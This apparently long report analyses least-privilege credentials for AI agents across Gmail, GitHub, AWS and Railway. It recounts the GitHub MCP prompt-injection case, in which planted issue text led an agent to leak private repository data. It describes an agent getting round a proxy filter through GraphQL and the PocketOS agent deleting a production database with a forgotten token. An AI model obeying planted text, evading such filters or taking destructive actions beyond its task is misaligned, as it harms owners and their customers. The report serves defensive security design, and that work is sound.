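The narrowest workable arrangement for this task uses a separate mailbox for reading and a fixed form for replying. The owner forwards the complaint to the assistant's mailbox, which accepts mail only from the owner's verified address. A mail program outside the sandbox reads the complaint and gives the assistant its text. When the export works again, the assistant gives the program the wording of a reply, and the program handles everything else:

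```
Read:   the assistant's mailbox        (gmail.readonly, assistant's account)
Send:   one message from the owner     (gmail.send, owner's account)
        to           = address in the customer's record
        cc, bcc      = none
        attachments  = none
        text         = exactly what the owner approved
```

With Microsoft, the corresponding permissions are Mail.Read for the assistant's mailbox and Mail.Send for the owner's. The assistant has no mail token, and no credential in the arrangement can read or delete the owner's mail. The owner must forward one email and approve one reply. The customer gets the reply from the person she wrote to, but if she writes back, the owner must forward that message too.

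The assistant still reads a stranger's text, which could influence the code it writes. It can also put material from the logs into the reply, and only the owner can catch this, by reading the reply before it goes out. If someone else has gained access to the customer's mailbox, they will receive the reply. The program's sending token is the biggest risk, because Gmail does not enforce the limit of one message to one customer. Anyone who stole the token could email every customer in the owner's name, perhaps asking them to pay the next invoice into a new bank account.

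## Code repositories

The two-line fix for the failed export belongs in one repository, `export-service`. The assistant has to read the code there, upload a corrected copy and ask the owner to accept it. GitHub can issue a credential almost that narrow, which neither Gmail nor Microsoft can do for a mailbox. GitHub also still issues much broader credentials, which some jobs require.

### GitHub's tokens

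A classic personal access token, the oldest kind, acts for the user who created it. A fine-grained personal access token does too, but it can be given far less access. An installation token belongs to a GitHub App, a registered program with its own identity that an account's owner installs on chosen repositories. The table draws on *Managing your personal access tokens* and GitHub's instructions for app developers.

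| | Classic | Fine-grained | App installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Every one the user can reach | All or selected ones under a single owner, plus read access to every public repository | All those in the installation, or up to 500 named ones |
| Permissions | Broad scopes | A separate level for code, issues, pull requests and so on | The same kinds, but never more than the app has |
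| Lifetime | No limit unless the user sets one, though GitHub removes tokens unused for a year | 1 to 366 days, or no limit if the organisation allows it | One hour |

The main scope of a classic GitHub token, `repo`, grants both read and write access. On GitHub's tool server for agents, the tools for listing a repository's issues and uploading files to it both require this scope. Fine-grained tokens and GitHub apps share a more detailed set of permissions (GitHub, 2022), which can let an agent write code but only read issues.

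An installation token suits the failed export best, because the assistant has to read the logs to identify which repository needs the fix. A broker can hold the app's private key and, after the diagnosis, request a one-hour token for `export-service` alone. The request must specify the repository and the permissions, or GitHub will issue a token with all the access the installation allows. The private key can be used to obtain tokens for every repository in the installation, so it has to stay outside the sandbox.

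Fine-grained tokens don't cover every case, so some people still use classic ones. A freelancer who works on a client's repository as an outside collaborator needs a classic token, which also gives access to the freelancer's own repositories and perhaps other clients'. The same problem affects anyone who contributes to a public project without being a member. GitHub says it is working to support these cases with fine-grained tokens.

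### Two tools needed, 39 available

In the earlier example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent needs two tools to summarise a repository's issues but has about 40. The example assumes a classic token with the `repo` scope. The tool list that GitHub (2026) published with a June version of its server supports their figures. With the default settings and a token that has only this scope, an agent can use 39 tools, but the summary needs only `list_issues` and `issue_read`. Sixteen of the 39 can make changes, such as merging a pull request, deleting a file or creating a repository. Turning on the optional tool groups would add more, including one that starts automated workflows.

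The server's read-only mode lets an owner shorten this list without changing the token. According to GitHub (2026), the server also hides any tool that a classic token's scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to refuse forbidden calls.

Hiding a tool helps the model choose the right one, but it doesn't reduce the token's permissions. If the agent's code can read the token, it can call GitHub directly and do whatever the token allows.

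### Private information in a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes first-hand the GitHub attack mentioned in earlier sections, which relied on this surplus. Two researchers at the company, which sells security tools for agents, set up a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple game. They then posted an issue in the public repository, as anyone on GitHub could, with instructions meant for an agent.

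The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could now read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

The researchers give no success rate, and newer models resist such instructions better. The application also asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, though the researchers say many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Because every tool worked as GitHub intended, Invariant Labs calls the problem architectural and argues that GitHub can't solve it by patching the server.

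A fine-grained token with read access to only the public repository would have stopped the attack, because the agent could not have opened the private repositories or written the pull request. But as Parkinson and colleagues point out, the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the task after that might involve another repository. An owner who is tired of issuing tokens will be tempted to create one that covers all three tasks, which would allow the attack to work again.

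If the token for the build repair lets the agent read and write only the public repository, the agent has no private code to publish. Invariant Labs proposes a similar limit outside the token, a rule that blocks any call naming a different repository from an earlier call in the session. Limiting the agent to one repository suits most repairs but prevents legitimate work across repositories, such as copying a fix from a private library into a public one.

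GitHub also offers a lockdown mode, described in December 2025, that limits what the agent reads (GitHub, 2025). In public repositories, its tool server withholds text whose author doesn't have permission to upload code there. This removes the kind of text the attack relied on, but it also hides most users' bug reports, which are often what the owner wants summarized. GitHub's list of affected tools doesn't mention `list_issues`, so an owner should check what the agent can still read.

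### Working on a copy

Most work on code doesn't require access to the live account. Git, the version control system that GitHub uses, lets the assistant download the repository into its container, reproduce the crash, change the two lines and run the tests. If it ruins the copy, the owner can discard the container. Only the finished change has to go back:

1. The assistant uploads the change to a new branch, a separate version that leaves the main code alone.
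2. It opens a pull request.
3. The owner reads the two changed lines and the test results, then accepts or rejects the change.
4. If the fix later proves wrong, the owner can restore the earlier version from the history.

Repositories are the easiest of the accounts to combine with a sandbox because the assistant can try ten versions of a fix in private, whereas it can't test how a customer will react to a reply before sending it.

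The owner has to enforce the review, because GitHub's permission to write code doesn't distinguish a new branch from the main one. GitHub's ready-made template for a token that can update code and open a pull request includes the words "push it to main" in its description. A branch rule can block direct pushes to the main branch and require another person's approval. This works better with an installation token, because the pull request then comes from the app and the owner can review it as someone else's work.

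Version history doesn't restore a deleted issue or a changed setting. An agent with permission to overwrite the history can also remove earlier versions from GitHub, though they often survive in other people's copies.

A repository's version history can't undo a leak. If a private file containing a password appears in a public pull request, the owner can change the password but can't make the exposed source code secret again.

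### How a build can reach deployment secrets

Many repositories build, test and deploy their code automatically. On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository lists the events that start this process and the commands to run, and GitHub normally runs them on a new virtual machine. A workflow that deploys code must log in to the cloud provider, often with a credential that the owner has stored on GitHub as a secret. GitHub also gives each workflow a token for the repository.

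An agent that can change what a workflow runs may gain authority that nobody gave it. Suppose the workflow that tests `export-service` runs a script from the repository, and hostile text in the customer's email leads the assistant to make that script send out the workflow's secrets. The assistant uploads its branch and opens a pull request, and the tests start before the owner has looked at it. The script then runs on GitHub's machine, outside the limits of the assistant's sandbox.

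In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022), Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues describe how a changed script can leak secrets this way. By default, GitHub withheld secrets from pull requests that came from an outsider's copy of the repository but shared them with pull requests from within the repository. An assistant with write access works within the repository, so its unreviewed code could receive those secrets. They also found that every step of a workflow could read all the secrets the workflow mentioned, including those meant for another step.

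Fine-grained tokens have a separate permission for editing workflow files. The template mentioned above includes it, with a note advising users to remove it if they don't need it. Without this permission, the assistant can't add a workflow or change the events that start one. But it can still change the scripts and tests that an existing workflow runs.

Koishybayev and colleagues also examined the workflows' own tokens. They collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories, using records up to July 2021, and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged. They counted a workflow as over-privileged if its file had no `permissions` field, in which case it received write access to the repository by default. Only about 900 workflows had the field, and 62% of those set it to read-only.

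Almost nobody changed the default, but the figure doesn't measure how many workflows had more access than they needed. Some workflows need write access to the repository, for example to publish a release. The sample probably included unusually many of these, because the researchers found repositories by looking for activity by GitHub's automated user.

Developers may have become more careful since then. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows in its sample had no permissions setting, though it didn't examine the same repositories. Owners can also set a read-only default for a whole repository, so a missing setting doesn't always mean write access.

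For the failed export, the owner can run the tests on the assistant's branch with a read-only token and no secrets. A separate workflow can hold the deployment secrets and run only after the owner accepts the change. The owner has to review changes to build scripts as carefully as changes to the export code, because both will run with those secrets. The damage a bad deployment could do depends on the deployment's role in the cloud account.

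### Filtering requests by repository and method

A token that lets the assistant upload a branch and open a pull request may also let it merge that request. A proxy outside the sandbox can separate these operations. In GitHub's main API, the address of a request about a repository normally includes the repository's name, and the request's method indicates whether it reads (GET) or changes something (POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE). For the failed export, the proxy's rules might be:

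```
allow  GET   /repos/company/export-service/...
allow  POST  /repos/company/export-service/pulls
block  every other API request
```

These rules allow the assistant to open a pull request but not to merge it, because merging uses a different method and address. Git pushes are sent separately and need their own rule. A push's address identifies the repository but not the branch, so a proxy that checks only addresses can't protect the main branch, and the owner still needs the branch rule.

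In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos describes a gap in a proxy of this kind. He develops Airut, a system that lets people assign tasks to Claude Code by email and Slack. Airut combined the proxy with a broker and a token for two repositories, and Haulos had Claude test its defences every night. After several rounds, Claude created an issue in a third repository, although the proxy's rules were supposed to block this.

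Claude had used GitHub's other API, GraphQL, where every request goes to the same address by POST. The repository and operation appear only in the request body, which the proxy didn't read. The token didn't block the request either, because the third repository was public and, according to Haulos, GitHub lets any logged-in user or app open issues in public repositories. If so, a hijacked agent could post private code in an issue on the attacker's own repository. The gap may not affect every kind of token. Haulos reports testing this only within his own organisation, and according to GitHub's documentation, fine-grained personal tokens have read-only access to other public repositories.

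GitHub's command-line program uses GraphQL for routine jobs such as listing pull requests, so Haulos couldn't block it entirely. Instead, he made the proxy read each request's body, reject requests about repositories outside the token's list and, where the owner wants it, allow only approved operations. This required GitHub-specific code, and he warns that extra code in a security tool can introduce bugs. He also had to sandbox the build workflows, since they could otherwise send data out without passing through the proxy.

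This kind of filter is worth adding to a narrow token because it can block individual operations that GitHub's permissions group together. It is a poor substitute for a narrow token, because if the developer overlooks a type of request, the agent can use it to do anything the token allows. The filter also wouldn't stop the assistant from copying customers' data from the logs into the description of a permitted pull request.

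GitHub's own system for running agents in workflows creates pull requests outside the agent's sandbox. The owner in the failed export case could do the same. The assistant would save its two-line change as a file, and a small program outside the sandbox would check that the change affected only the export code, upload it to a new branch and open the pull request. The assistant would then need a copy of the repository but no GitHub credential. This suits a repair that ends with one pull request. If the agent also had to answer a reviewer's comments or restart failed tests, the program would need to support those operations too.

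## Cloud accounts

The assistant needs the cloud account twice to fix the failed export, first to read the export job's logs and later to replace the running job with the corrected version. The same account holds the customer database. If the company uses Amazon Web Services (AWS), the account's owner can grant permission for a single operation on a single resource. AWS can therefore limit the assistant to reading this job's logs far more precisely than a mail provider could limit it to reading one email thread.

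### How AWS decides on a request

AWS customers set permissions in policies, which are documents that allow or deny specific operations on specific resources. A policy can be attached to a user, who has a lasting password or key, or to a role, which has neither. To use a role, a program requests a session from AWS and receives keys that stop working when the session expires.

The program can attach a session policy to that request. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, the session has only the permissions that both the role's policy and the session policy allow. KodeKloud's *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs*, a guide from a training company, gives the example of an agent that investigates faults. The agent's role covers many tasks, but each session lasts 15 minutes and can read only one store of log files.

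Two other kinds of policy set an upper limit. A permissions boundary caps what one role or user can do, even if somebody later attaches a broader policy to it. A service control policy caps whole accounts within an organisation. As Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works* explains, neither kind grants anything by itself. In the usual case, the effective permissions are:

```
role's policy ∩ session policy ∩ boundary ∩ service control policy
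```

The table applies this to a session where the assistant is looking for the fault and somebody has carelessly given the assistant's role permission to create users.

| Operation | Role | Session | Boundary | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the export job's logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the billing job's logs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Update the export job | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
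| Create a cloud user | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Delete the customer database | No | No | No | No | Refused |

Without the session policy, the assistant could also read the billing logs and update the export job. It still couldn't create a user, because the permissions boundary blocks that action despite the careless grant.

The program that requests the session decides whether to attach a session policy. If the assistant's code can make the request, hostile text could lead the assistant to omit the policy. A broker outside the sandbox should therefore request the session and give the assistant only the temporary keys.

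The formula has an exception. Some resources, such as file stores, can have their own policies, which add permissions. According to AWS, for some kinds of identity, such a policy can allow an operation that the boundary or session policy neither allows nor explicitly denies. An explicit denial prevents this because it overrides every grant. KodeKloud's sample session policy explicitly denies all changes to identities and several kinds of deletion.

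### Why cloud access stays broad

Few organisations use this precision. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities, meaning people and programs, used only 1% of their permissions, a figure Parkinson and colleagues cite. The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments across AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. More than half of the identities were "super admins" with every permission on every resource. Over 60% had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days.

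Those other two findings probably explain much of the 1%. The three clouds together had more than 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who used 400 of them would still be at about 1%. Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated the average or chose the organisations, and the report promotes a Microsoft product that finds and removes unused permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* gave a figure of 2%, out of 51,000 permissions. The exact percentage matters little, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large excess.

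Part of the reason is that narrow policies take a lot of work to write. For the policies in the table above, the owner has to find the name of each operation and the identifier of each log and job, in a system with thousands of both. If the owner leaves one out, the agent is refused access in the middle of its work. After several refusals, the owner may be tempted to give the agent an administrator's role instead.

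The owner also can't know in advance every permission the assistant will need. The assistant might find in the logs that the export crashes while reading the product table, and then need to see how the table is organised. After that, it might need to check the job's settings and then the database's version. Microsoft recommends trimming permissions to match past use and granting others on demand. This suits a backup script that does the same thing every night. An agent's past repairs are a poorer guide, because fixing last month's network fault took different operations from those needed for this month's apostrophe error. Granting permissions on demand also brings back the approval prompts that people stop reading.

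Even a broad read-only role can expose credentials. For example, Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from text files, keeps a record of what it has built. KodeKloud warns that this record often contains database passwords and private keys in plain text.

#### Permissions that lead to others

Some permissions let an agent gain others. An agent that can attach policies to its own role can make itself an administrator, unless a permissions boundary or an explicit denial prevents it. If it can create an access key for another user, it can act as that user. KodeKloud recommends denying these operations before any others.

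An agent can also use another role's permissions without changing any policy. If it runs on a cloud machine, it may be able to get the temporary keys of the machine's role from a local address called the metadata service. A sandbox on such a machine should block that address. An agent that can change a job's code can make the job do anything the job's role permits. AWS has a category for operations that manage permissions, but it classes updating a job's code as an ordinary write, so an owner who removed everything in the permissions category would leave this route open.

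The borrowed role may be powerful. Microsoft's 2023 report found that more than 70% of AWS accounts had at least one virtual machine that could access every file store in the account. An agent that could deploy code to such a machine could read all of those stores.

### Reading the logs and redeploying

For the failed export, the owner can divide the work among three roles:

| Role | Who uses it | What it allows |
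|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The assistant, for 15 minutes at a time | Read the export job's logs |
| Deployment | The deployment workflow, after the owner accepts the change | Update the export job |
| Export | The export job itself | Read the tables it exports and write the export file |

The assistant never holds a credential that can change the cloud account. KodeKloud recommends a similar split for Terraform, in which the agent uses read-only access to produce a plan of the changes, a person reviews it, and a separate identity carries out the saved plan. This keeps the agent from altering the plan after the review. The reviewer has to look for replacements as well as deletions, because Terraform makes some changes by deleting a resource and creating a new one, which can lose the data if the resource is a database.

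The third role, which the corrected code runs under, is the easiest to overlook. AWS can't distinguish reading a table to export it from reading it to send it to a stranger. The owner can limit the damage by restricting which tables the job can read and which addresses it can contact. Beyond that, the owner has to rely on reading the two changed lines.

This arrangement is slow if the first fix fails, because each new attempt needs another review. During an overnight outage, the owner might prefer to let the assistant update that one job directly. The job's previous version should be ready to restore, but restoring it won't undo any changes the faulty version made to the data.

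### The PocketOS deletion

Railway's permissions are much less precise than AWS's. Crane, the founder of the company whose data was deleted, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On the afternoon of 24 April 2026, the agent was working in staging, the company's test environment, when it used the forgotten domain token to delete the production volume. Its request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

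The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted an instruction never to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The rule's wording didn't cover a call to a cloud provider, though its purpose was clear.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He restored the newest backup he could use, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. He later confirmed that Railway had recovered the database, according to Financial Express.

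Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited access. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest of four access levels. He conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway's *Public API* describes tokens limited to one workspace, or to one environment within a project, such as staging. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, but these tokens aren't limited to particular operations, and the permissions Railway lists for outside applications distinguish only viewers, members and administrators. A token for the production environment would have reached fewer systems, but it might still have been able to delete the production volume.

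They also differ on the backups. Crane said they disappeared with the volume, and Railway had warned in its documentation in February that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. He didn't say which copy Railway used. Either way, Crane couldn't restore the recent data himself.

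### Which designs would have stopped it

| Design | Would it have stopped the deletion? | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| File limits | Yes, if they hid the token | Keeping the token out of every folder the agent could read |
| Egress allowlist | Only if it excluded Railway | A staging task that didn't need Railway's interface |
| Staging-only token for the agent | Not by itself | Removing every other token within reach |
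| Domains-only token | Yes | A permission Railway didn't list |
| Short-lived token | Yes, if it had expired | A new token for each change of domain |
| Broker | Yes, with the right rules | Moving the domain token into the broker and blocking deletion there |
| Approval by a person | Possibly | A prompt that identified the volume as production |
| Fixed rule against deleting volumes | Yes | A checkpoint the agent couldn't bypass |
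| Limits on combining data and channels | No | Not applicable, since nobody reported hostile text |

The agent didn't use a credential issued for its task, so issuing short-lived credentials for each task would have offered no protection until the owner had found and revoked the old ones. KodeKloud overlooks this when it argues that short-lived credentials would make the incident "structurally impossible". Its other advice, to search repositories for forgotten tokens, would have been more useful here.

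Whether a person would have stopped the deletion depends on what the approval prompt displayed. The request identified the volume by an ID beginning "3d2c42fb" and did not mark it as production, so a developer who expected the agent to clean up staging might well have approved it. A second model could have objected that nobody had asked for a deletion, but it would have been no better able to tell which volume was at risk.

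A fixed rule against deleting any volume would have avoided that uncertainty. Railway uses GraphQL, so a proxy enforcing it would have had to read the body of each request, as Haulos's proxy does for GitHub. Railway could also have made the check itself. Crane wants providers to demand a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. An agent can type a name, so the text message is better, provided the agent can't read the owner's messages.

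Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own tool server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. His claim that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent could still misuse a permitted tool, or ignore the server and use a token from a file, as this one did. In June 2026, the source code of Railway's command-line program still requested administrator access to workspaces and projects by default at login.

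### Separate accounts for experiments

An owner can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes by letting it experiment in a separate account. On AWS, a company can have several accounts, and a role in one has no access to another unless someone grants it. The owner could give the agent wide permissions in an experimental account that contains a copy of the export job and some invented customers. The agent could then delete and rebuild the copy repeatedly without affecting the real one. A record of the operations it used would also help the owner write a narrow role for production, since it's hard to know in advance which permissions the agent will need.

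The copy has to resemble the original closely enough to reproduce the fault. If the export fails on product names with apostrophes, it will still work in a copy where none of the invented products has one. Copying the real product table would fix that, but copying the customer database as well would put private data in an account with loose controls.

The credentials have to be separate too. A separate staging account would not have helped PocketOS if somebody had left a production token in it.

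A later model repeated the PocketOS confusion between test and production systems. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

### Delayed deletion and backups

The 48-hour deletion delay that Railway has since extended to its interface wouldn't have stopped the agent's request, but it would have let Crane reverse the deletion the same afternoon. Somebody still has to notice in time, and a volume deleted at 5 p.m. on a Friday is permanently lost at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The delay also covers only deletion. In *Production Data Loss*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer learned that a wiped volume has no such grace period. An agent can also empty a table or overwrite every price with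 zero without deleting the volume.

Backups cover more of these cases. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds for Postgres databases. Volume snapshots capture the database at fixed times, such as once a day. Point-in-time recovery can return it to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, such as just before an agent emptied a table. A dump is a separate copy that the owner can store anywhere. According to the guide, only dumps stored elsewhere survive the deletion of the volume or the whole project.

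A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists a call for deleting backups, so a token with full access could remove them one by one. The instructions for automatic dumps store the copies in the same project as the database, though they mention that storage outside Railway also works. Outside storage is safer because a token like Crane's might reach both the database and any copies in the same project.

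The outside store needs its own credential, which Railway's instructions put in the backup job's settings. An agent that could read those settings could erase the old copies if the credential allowed deletion. The job should therefore hold a credential that can add copies but not delete or overwrite them. Some storage services can also lock a copy until a set date.

A dump made at three in the morning doesn't include that day's bookings, so a company like PocketOS would also want point-in-time recovery. Each extra copy also holds customer data that somebody could steal. Railway's guide advises owners to practise restoring a dump and to record how long it takes and how old the data is, both of which PocketOS found out during the emergency.

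## Why no single design has become standard

A domains-only token would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, and a read-only one would have protected Summer Yue's inbox. A developer who wants to connect one agent to a mailbox, a code host and a cloud account might hope for a single recommended design that covers all three. The case against such a design has five premises:

1. Nobody knows everything a general assistant will need before it starts work.
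2. The permissions that services offer can't express the purpose of a task.
3. An agent with just enough authority for its task can misuse that authority through the same calls.
4. People, classifiers and fixed rules that judge an agent's calls all make mistakes or block useful work.
5. The losses that owners can tolerate differ from one deployment to another.

If these are true, no one set of permissions and checks will suit every general assistant.

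### Needs that appear during the work

The owner in the failed export couldn't name the repository until the assistant had read the logs. The task therefore began without what Surapani and colleagues call an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the operations, objects, recipients and time that a task allows. A user who says "triage these tickets" gives a goal but none of those details. A model could write the envelope from the request, but it would then be setting its own limits, and a manipulated request could lead it to set overly broad ones.

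Granting everything that any likely task might need would avoid interruptions, but it brings back the excess permissions that Parkinson and colleagues warn about.

For some agents, a fixed role is a good standard answer, even when a language model does the reading. Suppose an agent reads each new invoice in one folder and enters the amount and due date in one table. Its developer can list those permissions in advance and test them for a month. Surapani and colleagues also consider limits on delegation less urgent for a single agent with a preset list of tools in one organisation.

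Templates could extend this approach to less predictable work. For example, the owner might enter a scheduled job's name in a repair template, which would let an assistant read that job's logs and propose a change to the repository that builds it. That would cover the apostrophe fault. If the fault were in a shared library in another repository, the assistant would have to stop or ask for more access. The premise is therefore strongest for assistants that often run into problems their templates don't cover.

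### Permissions that leave out the purpose

AWS can limit an assistant to one job's logs, but an assistant that can read them to find a crash can also read them to copy customers' names. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar problem in Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's hosted service for running agents. Amazon checks every call against the permissions of the agent's role, but the role doesn't identify the task or the person who requested it. If one agent calls another, it uses its own role's permissions rather than a narrower set of those the user delegated.

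More detailed permissions can reduce the problem. In another of their examples, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and a booking agent finds one for $847. A structured permission could specify the destination, the date and a maximum of $1,500, and a payment service that supported those fields could refuse a charge of $2,000. The service couldn't check whether $847 was the cheapest fare, because it never received the search results.

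Services could therefore make this premise less true by offering finer permissions, especially for payments and messages. The purpose of a request to "find the cause and fix it" is harder to enforce, because the cloud provider would have to judge which logs were relevant to the fault, which is what the assistant has to find out.

### Harm through permitted calls

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and observes that access controls determine whether an agent may take a type of action, not whether the user wants it taken now. One of those papers measured unrequested actions by coding agents in about 7,500 runs of harmless tasks. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Claude Code's permissions allowed the extra actions with or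 without that sentence.

Owners should include such a sentence, since adding it takes almost no effort. But it is only text in the model's context, and Yue's agent lost a similar instruction.

#### How three narrow grants combine

Suppose the owner gives the assistant permission to read the export job's logs, change the code in `export-service` and send one message to the customer. The job can contact only the customer database, its own log and the store for export files, and a separate check keeps other customers' records out of those files. Nothing on the assistant's list mentions the customer database. However:

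1. The assistant adds a line that writes each record to the log before exporting it, which is a common way to find the record that causes a crash.
2. The owner accepts the change, and the job runs with its own credential.
3. The assistant reads the log, which now contains every customer's record.
4. The assistant includes some of those records in its message to the customer.

The assistant has used only its listed permissions, yet it has sent private records to an outsider. Hostile text in the complaint could cause this, or the assistant could quote too much of the log while trying to explain the fault. Removing any one of the three grants would block this route.

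If A(...) stands for the effective authority that a set of grants provides, then:

```
A(logs) ∪ A(code) ∪ A(message)  ⊂  A(logs, code, message)
```

Together, the grants allow an agent to email other customers' records, which no single grant allows. Someone who reviews three grants separately makes three judgements, but there are four combinations of two or more grants. With ten grants, there are 1,013 such combinations.

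The three companies that provide the accounts can't easily notice the leak. The code host receives an ordinary change, the cloud provider receives a permitted request for logs, and the mail provider receives a message to an approved customer. The owner could catch the leak by reviewing the code change or by reading the reply before it goes out. Reading the reply is more likely to work, because the extra line of code will probably look reasonable. The owner could also prevent the leak by restricting the reply to fixed wording, or by removing personal data from the logs before the assistant reads them.

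#### Whether better models solve the problem

If models stopped following hostile text, this third premise would lose much of its force. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one success would be:

```
100 attempts:    1 − 0.999^100    ≈  9.5%
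1,000 attempts:  1 − 0.999^1,000  ≈ 63%
```

The 63% is an illustration, because real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic's result for 100 attempts is lower than the 9.5% expected from independent attempts with a 0.1% success rate, even though the attacker could adapt. Rounding might explain this, since a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give about 5% after 100 attempts. Attempts may also be correlated, so that if the first 50 versions of an attack fail, the next 50 will probably fail too. Treating 1,000 attempts as ten independent batches of 100, each with a 5–6% chance of success, gives a 40–46% chance of at least one success.

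An attacker could also do better than the calculation suggests by learning from each failure, or worse if somebody notices and blocks the early attempts. If the attacker sends the same email to 1,000 companies that use the same model, nearly all the attempts may succeed or nearly all may fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the average is still one success per 1,000 attempts, whether or not the attempts are independent.

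Later results vary with the test. The 720 failed attacks on auto mode in August 2026 are encouraging, but attacks with a 0.1% success rate would also fail in all 720 independent attempts about 49% of the time. In the multi-agent tests of CaMeL, the attack success rates without any protection were 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. These tests used different tasks and attacks, so their results don't show a trend.

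Better resistance lowers the risk and may justify giving an agent more access. It doesn't protect against a mistake like the one at PocketOS, or a harmful prompt that the user pastes in.

### Errors in judging each call

All three kinds of check were imperfect in the studies described earlier. Rashidi adds evidence from 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had deployed and published on GitHub. A language model looked for ways around the lists, and the researchers ran its suggestions in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. For example, a rule that blocks the usual command for deleting files may not block a short script that deletes them. A list of permitted commands avoids this weakness, but it also blocks any useful command its author forgot.

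One system in Rashidi's review reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, but a program that refused every call would also reduce it to 0%. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always omit the rate at which a defence refuses legitimate actions, so readers often can't tell how much it limits the agent's usefulness.

Combining checks can add little protection. In Anthropic's August study with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands and people missed 86.4%. If their mistakes were independent, having a typical tester also review every command would lower the miss rate only from 11% to 9.5%, though a careful expert would lower it more.

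Error rates will probably fall as models improve, but no check can be perfect when the owner hasn't decided what they want. If the owner says "clean up whatever is causing this" without having thought about database tables, neither a person nor a program can look up whether deleting one is authorised.

### Losses that different owners can accept

An owner who accepts an imperfect check has to choose between missing more harmful actions and blocking more useful ones. In Anthropic's March tests, using auto mode's stricter first stage alone lowered the share of overeager actions that it missed by 10.4 percentage points, but raised the share of ordinary calls that it wrongly blocked by 8.1 points. If the same differences applied to an agent with one harmful call in every 1,000, the stricter version would block about 780 more useful calls for each additional harmful action it stopped.

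If each wrongful block wastes a minute, the stricter version is worthwhile only when a harmful action wastes more than about 13 hours of work. An owner testing an agent on invented customers could repair most damage in minutes, so the more permissive version makes sense. A company that could lose its production database, as PocketOS did, should choose the stricter version. The 13-hour figure assumes an invented harm rate of one in 1,000, and at one in 100 it would fall to about 80 minutes.

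The losses a company will tolerate also change over time. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. The company now considers failures less likely and the work more valuable, though the potential damage hasn't shrunk. In April 2026, it nevertheless judged Claude Mythos Preview's potential for damage too high to release the model.

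The right design also depends on who supervises the agent, which is why Anthropic gave Claude Code and Cowork different boundaries. In the company's data, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. An office worker using Cowork who approved actions as freely might not notice when to interrupt.

A standards body that required the strictest controls for everyone would protect customer databases, but it would also make many low-risk uses too slow to be worthwhile. Some people would then run unapproved agents.

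### What follows from the premises

Every design has gaps, so somebody has to decide how much harm to risk for how much useful work. No single design has become standard because the same decision won't suit both an experimental account and a customer database. The gaps alone wouldn't prevent a standard, since seat belts are standard although they don't prevent every death.

Some designs may still be better than others, and components can be standard even when whole designs are not. For example, many companies can use the same token format while granting very different permissions. The conclusion doesn't apply to agents with fixed tasks, and it could weaken for general assistants if services offered finer permissions and checks made fewer mistakes.

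Using several layers of defence is good advice and could be called a standard answer, but it leaves the owner to decide which repositories the agent may change, what the checks should block and who may grant exceptions. Anthropic says defences should overlap, and Surapani and colleagues conclude that the strongest arrangement available today is a combination, not a single product. Two companies could both follow this advice, and one might let its agent deploy code overnight while the other forbids it.

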